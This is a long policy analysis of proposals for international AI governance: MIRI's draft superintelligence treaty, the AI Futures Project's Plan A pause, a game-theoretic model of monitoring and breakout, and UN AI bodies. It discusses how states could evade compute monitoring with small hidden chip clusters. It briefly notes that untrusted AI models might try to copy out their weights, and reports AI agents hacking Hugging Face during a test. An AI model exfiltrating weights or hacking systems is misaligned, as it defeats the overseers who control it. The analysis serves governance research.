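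Withdrawal clauses also differ in what reasons they require. The Moscow Treaty required three months' written notice but no explanation (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 2002). New START allowed a state to withdraw if the state itself judged that extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests". The NPT also requires a state to explain its reasons to the UN Security Council. None of these conditions can stop a determined government, though having to justify withdrawal publicly may make it slightly harder politically.

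One withdrawal does not always lead to another. The Soviet Union had said that an American exit from the ABM Treaty would justify leaving START I. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START I and signed the Moscow Treaty, evidently because it still valued limits on American weapons.

For AI, the length of the notice period matters less than what happens during it. A three-month notice period is slightly shorter than the hundred days that 29,000 chips would need for a training run of 10^26 operations. A party could use the notice period to collect chips and prepare its data, then start training on the day its obligations ended. The other parties would be safer if inspectors stayed and existing limits on moving chips applied until that day.

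A longer notice period would give more warning only if a state used the withdrawal clause. Russia instead suspended its participation in New START, which let it stop verification almost immediately while technically remaining in the treaty. An AI agreement could treat a prolonged refusal to provide data as notice of withdrawal, so that the other parties could begin agreed countermeasures after, say, 30 days. That would discourage suspension, but a temporary dispute or a pandemic could then end the agreement.

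## A draft treaty against superintelligence and the agency it would create

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty against artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such an AI, whereas New START limited weapons that the United States and Russia already had. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, so they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely.

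The draft exists in two versions. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an International Superintelligence Agency. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) replaces that agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. This text, dated November 2025, is evidently the later version, because it still contains a stray reference to the agency. MIRI was still summarising it in May 2026, and a shorter conference paper by Scher and colleagues refers readers to it for the articles. The rules below come from the November text unless noted.

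### What the treaty would forbid

Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Inspectors could not test what a developer intends, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development above its compute limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written consent from both American and Chinese inspectors on site |
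| Above 10^24 operations | Forbidden, unless the agency grants an exemption, for example for medical technology |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10^23 operations | Forbidden |

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody can predict how much training produces a dangerous model.

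Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would have to switch off any that inspectors could not verify.

The drafters estimate that 16 chips would need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. On the assumptions used earlier, a cheat with 290 chips could reach 10^24 in a hundred days, and satellites would not help find a site that small. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Enforcing the limit of 16 therefore depends on sales records, police powers and whistleblowers, which mostly means relying on each government to search its own territory honestly.

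A cap on compute would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in about 4.2 years, and anyone with 16 chips could then achieve it in a week without telling the agency.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. The agency would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay unrestricted. The earlier draft went further and restricted any gain in the efficiency of frontier methods and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

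### Joining, leaving and ending

The United States and China would start the coalition, and other states could join. Members could buy AI chips under supervision but would normally refuse to sell the chips or the machines that make them to outsiders. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this restriction would give states that import these goods a reason to join.

A member could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, the same test as in New START. During those months it would have to hand over or disable every cluster above the limit, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties. It would keep a member from using the notice period to prepare a forbidden training run, but only if the member complied, and a government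 that left to build more powerful AI would have little reason to surrender the chips it needed. The drafters also mention a firmer option that they left out of the treaty, a switch that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's chips.

The treaty has no end date. The report that accompanies it suggests lifting the restrictions after researchers have had years of success in making AI safe and experts agree on the methods, but the treaty's articles do not include these conditions. Repealing the articles would require both the United States and China to agree.

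### Two governments at the top

The two versions differ most in who controls the agency.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| All members | A conference with one vote each sets policy and the budget | No voting body; a review conference every three years |
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
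| Council decisions | Mostly by majority, with no vetoes | By consensus |
| Staff | Technical Secretariat | Coalition Technical Body |
| Regular budget | All members pay | Council members pay |

In the November draft, the Executive Council sets policy, approves inspections and appoints the director-general, who runs the technical body for four years and may serve a second term. The Council can dismiss the director-general, but only if both governments agree. A director-general who favoured one side could therefore stay in office with that side's support.

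The technical body has the same seven divisions that *Article III* of the earlier draft gave to the Technical Secretariat. One division tracks chips and their manufacture, and another checks how declared chips are being used. Research Controls decides which research to ban or monitor. Information Consolidation collects declarations, tips and intelligence, and Technical Reviews tests new models to see whether the limits need changing. Of the other two, one handles administration and finance, and the other handles legal matters and compliance.

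This body would be much less independent than the IAEA. It would have to pass everything it received to the United States and China, which would also run their own verification efforts. In the earlier draft, a training run of permitted size could go ahead if the agency had not replied within 30 days, although the agency could ask for more time. In the November draft, a run cannot start until both the American and the Chinese inspector have approved it. Either inspector could hold up a permitted project in the other's country without giving a reason.

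### From a tip to a penalty

Suppose an electrician reports an unregistered warehouse with 290 AI chips in a member state that is not on the Council. The case would go through these steps:

1. Information Consolidation receives the tip and protects the electrician's identity. Members must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.
2. Another member raises the matter with the accused state, which must reply within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days.
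3. If the explanation is unconvincing, the other member requests a challenge inspection. The United States and China must both approve it.
4. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The accused state and the accuser must both approve the inspectors.
5. The Council decides whether the state broke the treaty. It can order more monitoring, take chips away, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

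If the accused state used all its time, this would take about six days, plus the Council's deliberations. That is fast enough in this case because 290 chips would need a hundred days to perform 10^24 operations. It is far too slow for the largest declared data centre, whose 1.1 million H100-equivalents could in theory perform them in 38 minutes. In practice, a run that small could not use that many chips efficiently, but inspectors would still need restrictions already in place, such as slow connections between groups of chips.

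Protective actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could take them without the Council's permission if it had "credible evidence" that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. The Council would review the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet these conditions.

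If the warehouse were in Nevada, the United States could veto the inspection and any finding against itself, because the draft doesn't suspend the vote of a member under suspicion. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. In the earlier MIRI draft, eight of the 15 council members could have sent inspectors to Nevada. Under the November text, China would have to rely on its own intelligence and choose between tolerating the violation, imposing sanctions, leaving the treaty and attacking a nuclear-armed state. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on their own verification anyway. They are probably right, but that means the agency would be least useful in a dispute between the United States and China, its two most important members.

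### Changing a limit in a day

The director-general could immediately lower a compute threshold, reduce the permitted cluster size or widen the research restrictions if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. By comparison, an adjustment under the ozone treaty normally takes at least a year, including advance notice.

Suppose someone discovers a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues cite this figure for the transformer, the design behind today's language models. To keep the same protection, the director-general would lower the limit above which training is banned from 10^24 to about 1.4 × 10^23 operations. If China refused to extend the change, the old limit would return on day 31, and developers could legally train models that would previously have needed 7.2 times the permitted compute.

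Each Council member also has a general veto over the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not make clear whether this veto applies during the 30 days. If it does, the emergency power would work only if neither government objected. The earlier draft avoided this problem by letting the Council decide by majority if it had not reached consensus within 24 hours.

Amending the articles themselves requires only the consent of both Council members. A country such as India would have no vote on a new obligation. If it objected, it could only leave the treaty, and it would then have to give up its chip clusters. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

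### Watching researchers

Research is harder to verify than chips. Scher (2025), one of the treaty's drafters, acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that benign AI is hard to tell from dangerous AI, according to the talk's summary. Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), which uses the November draft as its model, lists 28 possible mechanisms but doesn't test any of them. It considers their drawbacks only informally, so the last column below gives the most obvious ones.

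| What the mechanisms target | Number | Examples | Cost to privacy or science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, lie detectors, sting operations | Innocent researchers come under suspicion |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated review of all code, resident auditors, software that monitors employees, review before publication | Less privacy at work; slower and less open research |
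| Declared chips | 5 | Scanning what users ask and what models answer, reviewing training code and data | Ordinary users lose privacy too |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and the methods behind them, secret | Fewer outsiders can study them |

Small experiments are the main gap in the treaty's monitoring. The study cites research on two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind them with less computing power than eight H100s, half of what the treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If cheats tested a secret discovery in a monitored data centre, inspectors could notice the unfamiliar method in the training code. The study rates inspecting this code among the most useful checks, along with whistleblowers,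 intelligence gathering and automated monitoring.

A ban could work without catching everyone, because most researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. The study's guess is that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, the hundredfold reduction in required compute would take 42 years instead of 4.2. That would suit a treaty meant to last decades. But the estimate is speculative, and AI systems that do research could replace many of the people who stopped.

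False accusations would be a serious problem. Suppose inspectors gave lie-detector tests to 20,000 researchers, of whom 20 worked on secret projects. If the test caught 80% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 10% of the innocent, it would identify 16 violators and 1,998 innocent people. The study acknowledges that scientists have not established that such tests are reliable, and suggests using the results only to prompt further investigation. But an investigation could still damage an innocent researcher's career.

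The study warns that governments could use its mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. It prefers automated checks that involve a person only when they find something suspicious. Such checks would protect trade secrets and private messages better than human readers would, but people might still avoid asking certain questions if they knew software was scanning their messages.

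American nuclear law already treats information on weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether this rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on publishing AI methods would affect a much larger field, in which researchers routinely share their code. A gentler measure would be to pay researchers to change fields, much as an international centre founded in 1994 gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. The November draft dropped the earlier draft's proposal to monitor researchers' whereabouts, though the agency could still monitor where they work.

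### Less restrictive designs

In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train models above an agreed compute threshold only if they accepted audits of their models, security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

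The treaties differ mainly in what happens when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. MIRI's draft forbids training it, while the conditional treaty would allow the work to continue until an audit found a reason to stop. The conditional treaty would preserve more of AI's benefits, but it relies heavily on tests that can miss dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for such evidence because, once somebody had trained a dangerous model, governments would have to control it wherever it ran. This is a good argument against testing only finished models, but a weaker one against testing during training, which their own draft uses for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations.

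In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues describe four separate institutions, none of which requires a halt:

- A commission would help experts agree on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI.
- A governance organisation would set safety standards, help states adopt them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A collaborative would give more countries access to frontier AI.
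- A safety project would bring leading researchers together to work on making AI safe.

The governance organisation most resembles MIRI's agency, but it could start with standards and add monitoring later. Separate bodies would be easier to set up, and the failure of one would not end the others. The collaborative would give poorer countries a stronger reason to take part than permission to keep supervised chips, but it could spread the technology that MIRI wants to contain.

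Supporters of these designs could still agree on the first steps. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its treaty all at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and give each other notice of large training runs. Limits and inspections would come later.

### Do the drafters' replies succeed?

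Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. They argue that an unrestricted race is worse, because a superintelligence that its makers could control might leave one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology. The comparison is reasonable for anyone who thinks such a system is likely soon, but it does not answer the objection that the treaty gives two governments power over all its other members. The drafters defend the small Council as faster and closer to the real distribution of power. But speed cannot justify denying other members a vote on amendments, since the director-general already has emergency powers. Under the draft, those members also cannot appeal against the Council. Restoring the earlier draft's conference would make the agency more accountable, though the United States and China might then be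 less willing to join.

Scher and colleagues defend the draft's rules on military force by arguing that states would attack a project they saw as a mortal threat whatever a treaty said, so clear rules would deter violations and limit abuse. The rules could restrain an attack on a small state, but they would do much less to restrain the United States or China, since each could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Non-members would also have made no promise to refrain from retaliating. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and many governments would not accept that a training run is an armed attack.

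The drafters cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Those strikes damaged nuclear facilities, but they also caused inspectors to lose track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly destroy some chips and leave nobody able to account for the rest. The drafters' reply therefore shows why states might use force, but it does not show that force would make the treaty more stable.

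One reply to the concern about lost benefits is that people could keep using existing models and the agency could exempt medical and other specialised systems from the limits. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2025. In August of that year, the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the development of superintelligence. Less than a year later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicted that AI systems would do a substantial share of AI research by the time an agreement took effect. It therefore considers scanning everything that capable models do, or letting chips run only approved models. Governments might have to restrict more of the promised access the longer they wait.

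Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries paused, someone elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. They expect the two powers to bring in nearly every other country through access to chips, diplomatic pressure and sanctions, which is plausible for countries that depend on imported chips.

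The treaty does not help if the United States or China refuses to sign. The drafters admit that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should change their leaders' minds. A leader could accept that estimate and still refuse, for fear that the other side would cheat and the agency could not stop it. The veto over inspections makes that fear more reasonable, although it may also persuade both governments to sign.

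## Plan A: could monitoring outlast a five-year pause?

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, but Plan A, which the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026, would pause frontier AI for only five years. The project is a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

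Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. In the early 2030s companies could keep training better models, but only up to a ceiling that both governments would raise together. The governments would stop raising it in 2035, when the best models matched top human experts, and resume in 2040.

### What the two countries would inspect

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes three steps. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing chips, and move both new and existing chips into secure data centres that each side's auditors could enter. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. During the pause,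 developers could train models only in audited data centres and would have to make their research transparent.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. The scenario assumes a world stock of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the untraced 1.5% would be 3 million. That is more than four times Epoch AI's central estimate of the number smuggled into China by the end of 2025. On the assumptions used earlier, 3 million would be enough for about a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations at once, each using 29,000 chips. To rule out even one hidden cluster of that size, inspectors would have to account for 99.986% of the stock, and that percentage would rise as factories made more chips.

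*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres will take one or two years to develop. The project's list of further work, also titled *Plan A*, still includes developing the capacity to convert existing hardware so that it can run models but not train them. Under the slower estimates discussed earlier, enough chips would carry secure operation counters by the end of 2034. If work began now, that would just meet the 2035 deadline but miss the 2029 one.

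### What the pause is for

The five years are meant for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Millions or even billions of copies of expert-level models would do most of this research. Since the models might not be trustworthy, their operators would keep them in guarded data centres, monitor their actions and limit outgoing data so severely that copying out the weights would take decades. *Introducing Plan A* acknowledges that these precautions would not contain a superintelligence, so development has to stop before one is built.

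The economy would keep growing during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that output would roughly double every year and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers". Supporters of faster AI development, who dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity, had already criticised the plan.

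*Introducing Plan A* gives three main reasons not to pause for much longer. The agreement could collapse, a government could make dangerous progress on hidden chips, and better technology could let people train a dangerous model on too little hardware to detect. The AI Futures Project estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade in its first ten years. If that risk were the same every year, an agreement signed in 2029 would have a 47% chance of surviving intact until 2040.

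### Why a fixed limit weakens

A limit on compute becomes less effective as developers find ways to get the same capability from fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, the number of chips needed after n years is

chips = 29,000 / r^n

Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement that divides the number of chips needed for a given capability by three each year (r = 3). At that rate, a capability that once took 29,000 chips running for a hundred days would take 9,700 chips after one year and about 120 after five. The result is very sensitive to r, and the true rate is uncertain.

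| Yearly improvement in methods | Chips after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 19,300 | 12,900 | 3,800 |
| 2 times | 14,500 | 7,300 | 900 |
| 3 times | 9,700 | 3,200 | 120 |
| 5 times | 5,800 | 1,200 | 9 |

At a threefold annual rate, the cluster would shrink within a year to fewer than 10,000 chips. Satellite searches may fail below that size. After five years, the cluster would look like an ordinary office from outside. Governments could lower the limit to match, from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^23 operations, but inspectors would then have to find the smaller clusters too.

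The erosion might be less serious than this for two reasons. First, some improvements work only in large training runs, so they would not help someone with 120 chips. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Second, the frontier in 2035 will probably require far more than 10^26 operations. If it required a thousand times as many, the run would need 29 million H100-equivalents at first and about 120,000 after five years of threefold annual improvement, which would still be difficult to hide. The limit would therefore be better at stopping someone from passing the 2035 frontier than from reproducing an older but still dangerous model.

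Halting research would change the result more than any likely error in the estimate. If nobody improved the methods, the run would still need 29,000 chips of the same type after five years. If research fell to 10% of its previous level and progress slowed in proportion, the run would need about 16,700. Scher and colleagues would restrict research for this reason. Plan A would instead slow improvements in methods through safety rules, publish the research, and rely mainly on more compute for progress. The argument is that inspectors can guard chips but can't easily stop ideas from leaking.

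Critics in the same discussion wanted penalties for sharing discoveries, because someone might publish a method efficient enough to make the limits on data centres irrelevant. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could use it secretly. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups but leave it with the two governments best able to run a hidden project.

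### Gan's model of the response window

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled how long an agreement like Plan A could last. In the main example, one country leads and the other is six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable, continue safety research and keep installing chips. If the follower secretly resumes development, it progresses both through its own research and by adopting methods that have spread from the leader. Copying slows as the follower approaches the leader's level because there is less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap if the leader remains paused.

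A follower that breaks the agreement later starts from the same level but has more chips. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart. It shrinks even though neither country's best model has improved, so comparing the models would give no warning.

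As the time inspectors have to find a violation shrinks, the two countries need to pay for more intensive monitoring to deter one. Cooperation becomes impossible once that monitoring would cost either country more than it gains by avoiding a race.

Gan assumes that installed compute, K, doubles every six months:

K(t) = K(0) × 2^(t/6)

Here t is the number of months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research in the model, so this speed doubles every 12 months. In simplified notation, the follower's progress each month is

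progress = a × 2^(t/12) × p + δ × gap

The first term is the follower's own research. Its starting speed is a, and p is higher when the researchers have more capable AI to help them. The second term is copying, which closes a share δ (10.6%) of the remaining gap each month. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start, but only the research term grows with compute.

The rest of the model is a game between the two governments. Each gets a payoff of C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it breaks out successfully, R = 1.0 if both race, and S = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Inspectors who find violations at an average rate of m per month have a probability of 1 − e^(−mw) of finding one within a window of w months. If they find it in time, the other country restarts and both race. Breaking the agreement does not pay if

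m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)]

With these payoffs, ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and gains C − R = 1.5 by avoiding a race, so it will accept the agreement only if

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

That is one finding every 18 months on average. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least the critical window of 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one country would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

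| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. Gan supposes that it lowers the chance of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of a joint pause and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available at the start.

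These examples use a three-year pause. The limit for half-price monitoring is 31.8 months because a breakout after that would not succeed before the scheduled restart. In a five-year pause, the same equations give a limit of about three years, which would leave the last two years unprotected. Near the end of the pause, the window would be only about five weeks, and monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the original amount for cooperation to remain possible until then.

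### How far the dates can be trusted

No evidence determines the payoffs. Gan chose them and the cost of monitoring to illustrate how the model works. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the model does not independently test Plan A's assumptions. The payoffs also assume much less danger than the scenario does. With the scenario's risks, a race at the start would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even if it discovered a violation. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

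Even when the conditions hold, both governments might still race if each expects the other to. The cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time. This makes cheating unprofitable on average, but an attempted breakout would still probably succeed. To reduce the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, which neither would pay for even on the first day.

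Compute may grow more slowly than assumed, which would give an agreement more time. Epoch AI's figures on chip sales imply that installed compute doubles every nine months if growth stays steady. But the main example freezes development at a system that automates machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A would pause only once AI matched top human experts. Gan assumes that research at the higher level is about ten times as fast for the same compute, so a breakout from Plan A's pause could take much less time.

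Plan A would also make the rivals more alike, because both governments would raise the ceiling together and companies in both countries would see the same research. Between two countries with equal compute and equally capable AI, a secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so whether cooperation is possible depends on how large a lead is decisive. If a decisive lead is the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress, cooperation is possible until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, it is never possible. Using Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time in the formula for equal rivals extends the limit in the 12-month case only to month 17.1.

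A lead over the frozen frontier might not be decisive. In the main example, a follower that breaks out at the start and is not caught overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the next major level of AI first after its scheduled restart. A breakout would therefore matter mainly if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to attack or coerce the other country. Governments might fear this enough to abandon the pause anyway.

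The model includes only the financial cost of monitoring. As Coe and Vaynman argue, inspections can also reveal information that would help an attacker. Plan A would give foreign auditors access to nearly all of a country's AI chips, so a government might refuse long before the financial cost became too high. The model also assumes that every reported violation is real. A false alarm could lead the other country to restart, ending an agreement that nobody had broken.

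Gan also omits a limit that would slow a cheating country. Gan lets the country use its ordinary research programme, with all the growth in its compute, but if Plan A's inspections worked, a secret project would have only hidden chips. Suppose a country equal to its rival hid 1.5% of its compute, added no more, and used all of it for research. Progress that normally takes 12 months would then take about 100 months, or more than eight years, by Gan's rule relating compute to research speed. *Introducing Plan A* similarly estimates over a decade. The clock would then matter most if inspectors could not tell what declared data centres were doing, or if a government openly left the agreement and used all its chips.

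### What a cap on chip production would do

Governments could make the agreement last longer by limiting how much new compute factories may produce. In the simplest case, production stops completely when the pause begins. The follower in Gan's equations would then need about 15 months to catch up, however late it started. That is longer than the critical window of 6.89 months, so the agreement could last indefinitely as long as the payoffs and the cost of monitoring stayed the same.

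A milder cap would hold production at its rate when the pause began. The stock of compute would still grow, but by a constant amount each month instead of an increasing one:

K(t) = K(0) × (1 + 0.1155t)

The number 0.1155 is ln 2 / 6, the monthly growth rate of compute at the start of the pause if compute doubles every six months. After five years, the stock would be 7.9 times its original size with the cap and 1,024 times without it. Under normal growth, cooperation ends at month 18.9, when the stock is 8.9 times its original size. The capped stock would take until month 68 to reach that level, eight months after a five-year pause ends. Catching up from that point would also take longer, because compute would be growing more slowly.

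| Chip production during the pause | Limit in the main example | Limit for equal rivals, if a 12-month lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months | Month 18.9 | Month 12.4 |
| Production stays at its starting rate | After month 68 | About month 42 |
| Production stops | None | None |

Equal rivals would therefore need either cheaper monitoring or a stricter cap than constant chip production to complete the five-year pause. The cap would have to apply to total computing power, because a fixed number of chips would add more compute each year as chips improved. Inspectors could check the cap fairly easily, since few factories make advanced chips.

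Better methods could undo much of this benefit. If compute requirements fell threefold a year and the savings sped up secret research as much as extra chips would, the effect would be like doubling compute every 7.6 months. For equal rivals, stopping all chip production would then extend cooperation only from month 12.4 to about month 17. A cap on chips would work much better if combined with restrictions on research.

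It would also conflict with Plan A, which relies on growing compute for both safety and economic growth. Developers could use the extra compute to run safer but less efficient methods and more copies of the models working on alignment. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement preferred a version that heavily restricts the supply of compute and lets methods keep improving, but more slowly. They thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation.

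Plan A proposes to reduce the danger of growing compute by putting new data centres where the other side could attack them. The United States would build its new capacity in Mongolia, near China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its new data centres as it withdrew, so that neither could seize the other's, and both would return to smaller, previously agreed stocks of chips. This might prevent a sudden race with all the compute built during the agreement. But it would do little to stop a government from secretly misusing those data centres while the agreement lasted, and each government would have to trust the other to destroy its most valuable machines.

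## United Nations bodies and the network of AI safety institutes

Plan A and MIRI's draft treaty both rely on inspectors who have not yet been appointed. The international bodies that already work on AI have far weaker powers than those inspectors would. The United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual meeting, and several governments run institutes that test AI models and compare methods with one another.

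| Body | What it may see | Who pays | Who chooses the experts | What follows from its findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Published research and whatever others volunteer | Existing UN budgets and voluntary gifts | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | A yearly report that no government has to act on |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The panel's report | The same sources | Governments send their own delegates | A summary by the two co-chairs |
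| Network of national institutes | Public models, and others if the developer agrees | Each member government | Each member government | Advice and shared testing methods |

### A panel that cannot enter a laboratory

The UN created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can hold at most four seats between them. This cap prevents them from dominating the panel, but it also excludes many of the people who know frontier AI best.

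The panel's main task is to review existing research once a year. Its report may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, and it may not cover military AI. The resolution does not entitle the panel to test a model, read a company's records or enter a data centre. In September 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, invited experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute, according to the Arabic-language news site El Balad (2026). These experts could tell the panel about unpublished work, but a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

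The panel's funding is also uncertain. The resolution requires the secretary-general to support the panel "within existing resources" and encourages donations from states, companies and foundations. An AI company could therefore help fund a panel that assesses its products. Contributions must be public, which would reveal such a conflict of interest but not remove it.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026)). UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". According to the UN's summary, which beSpacific's *UN* reproduces, safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities, and governments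 need scientific evidence to regulate AI well, but it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

The panel's own design makes that problem worse. Published research lags behind what developers know, and a yearly report adds more delay.

Shorter briefs can partly make up for this. In July AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running. On 21 September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), which the campaign group Future of Life Institute published. Two months is quick for a committee of 40, but the panel was interpreting an incident that was already public, and an inspectorate would need to find failures that are not yet known.

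Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a separate review whose second edition came out in February 2026. Vietnam Investment Review (2026) reports that the report's advisers include nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments should not treat agreement between the two reviews as fully independent confirmation, since they have the same chair and draw on much of the same research.

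### Two days a year for every country

The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and researchers discuss AI at the meeting, and the co-chairs then write a non-binding summary. The first meeting took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026.

In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He also spoke about child safety, human rights, development funding and the electricity that data centres use. This range of topics gives poorer countries reasons to attend. According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in discussions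 on AI governance. The broad agenda also leaves little time to discuss how to check what a data centre computes.

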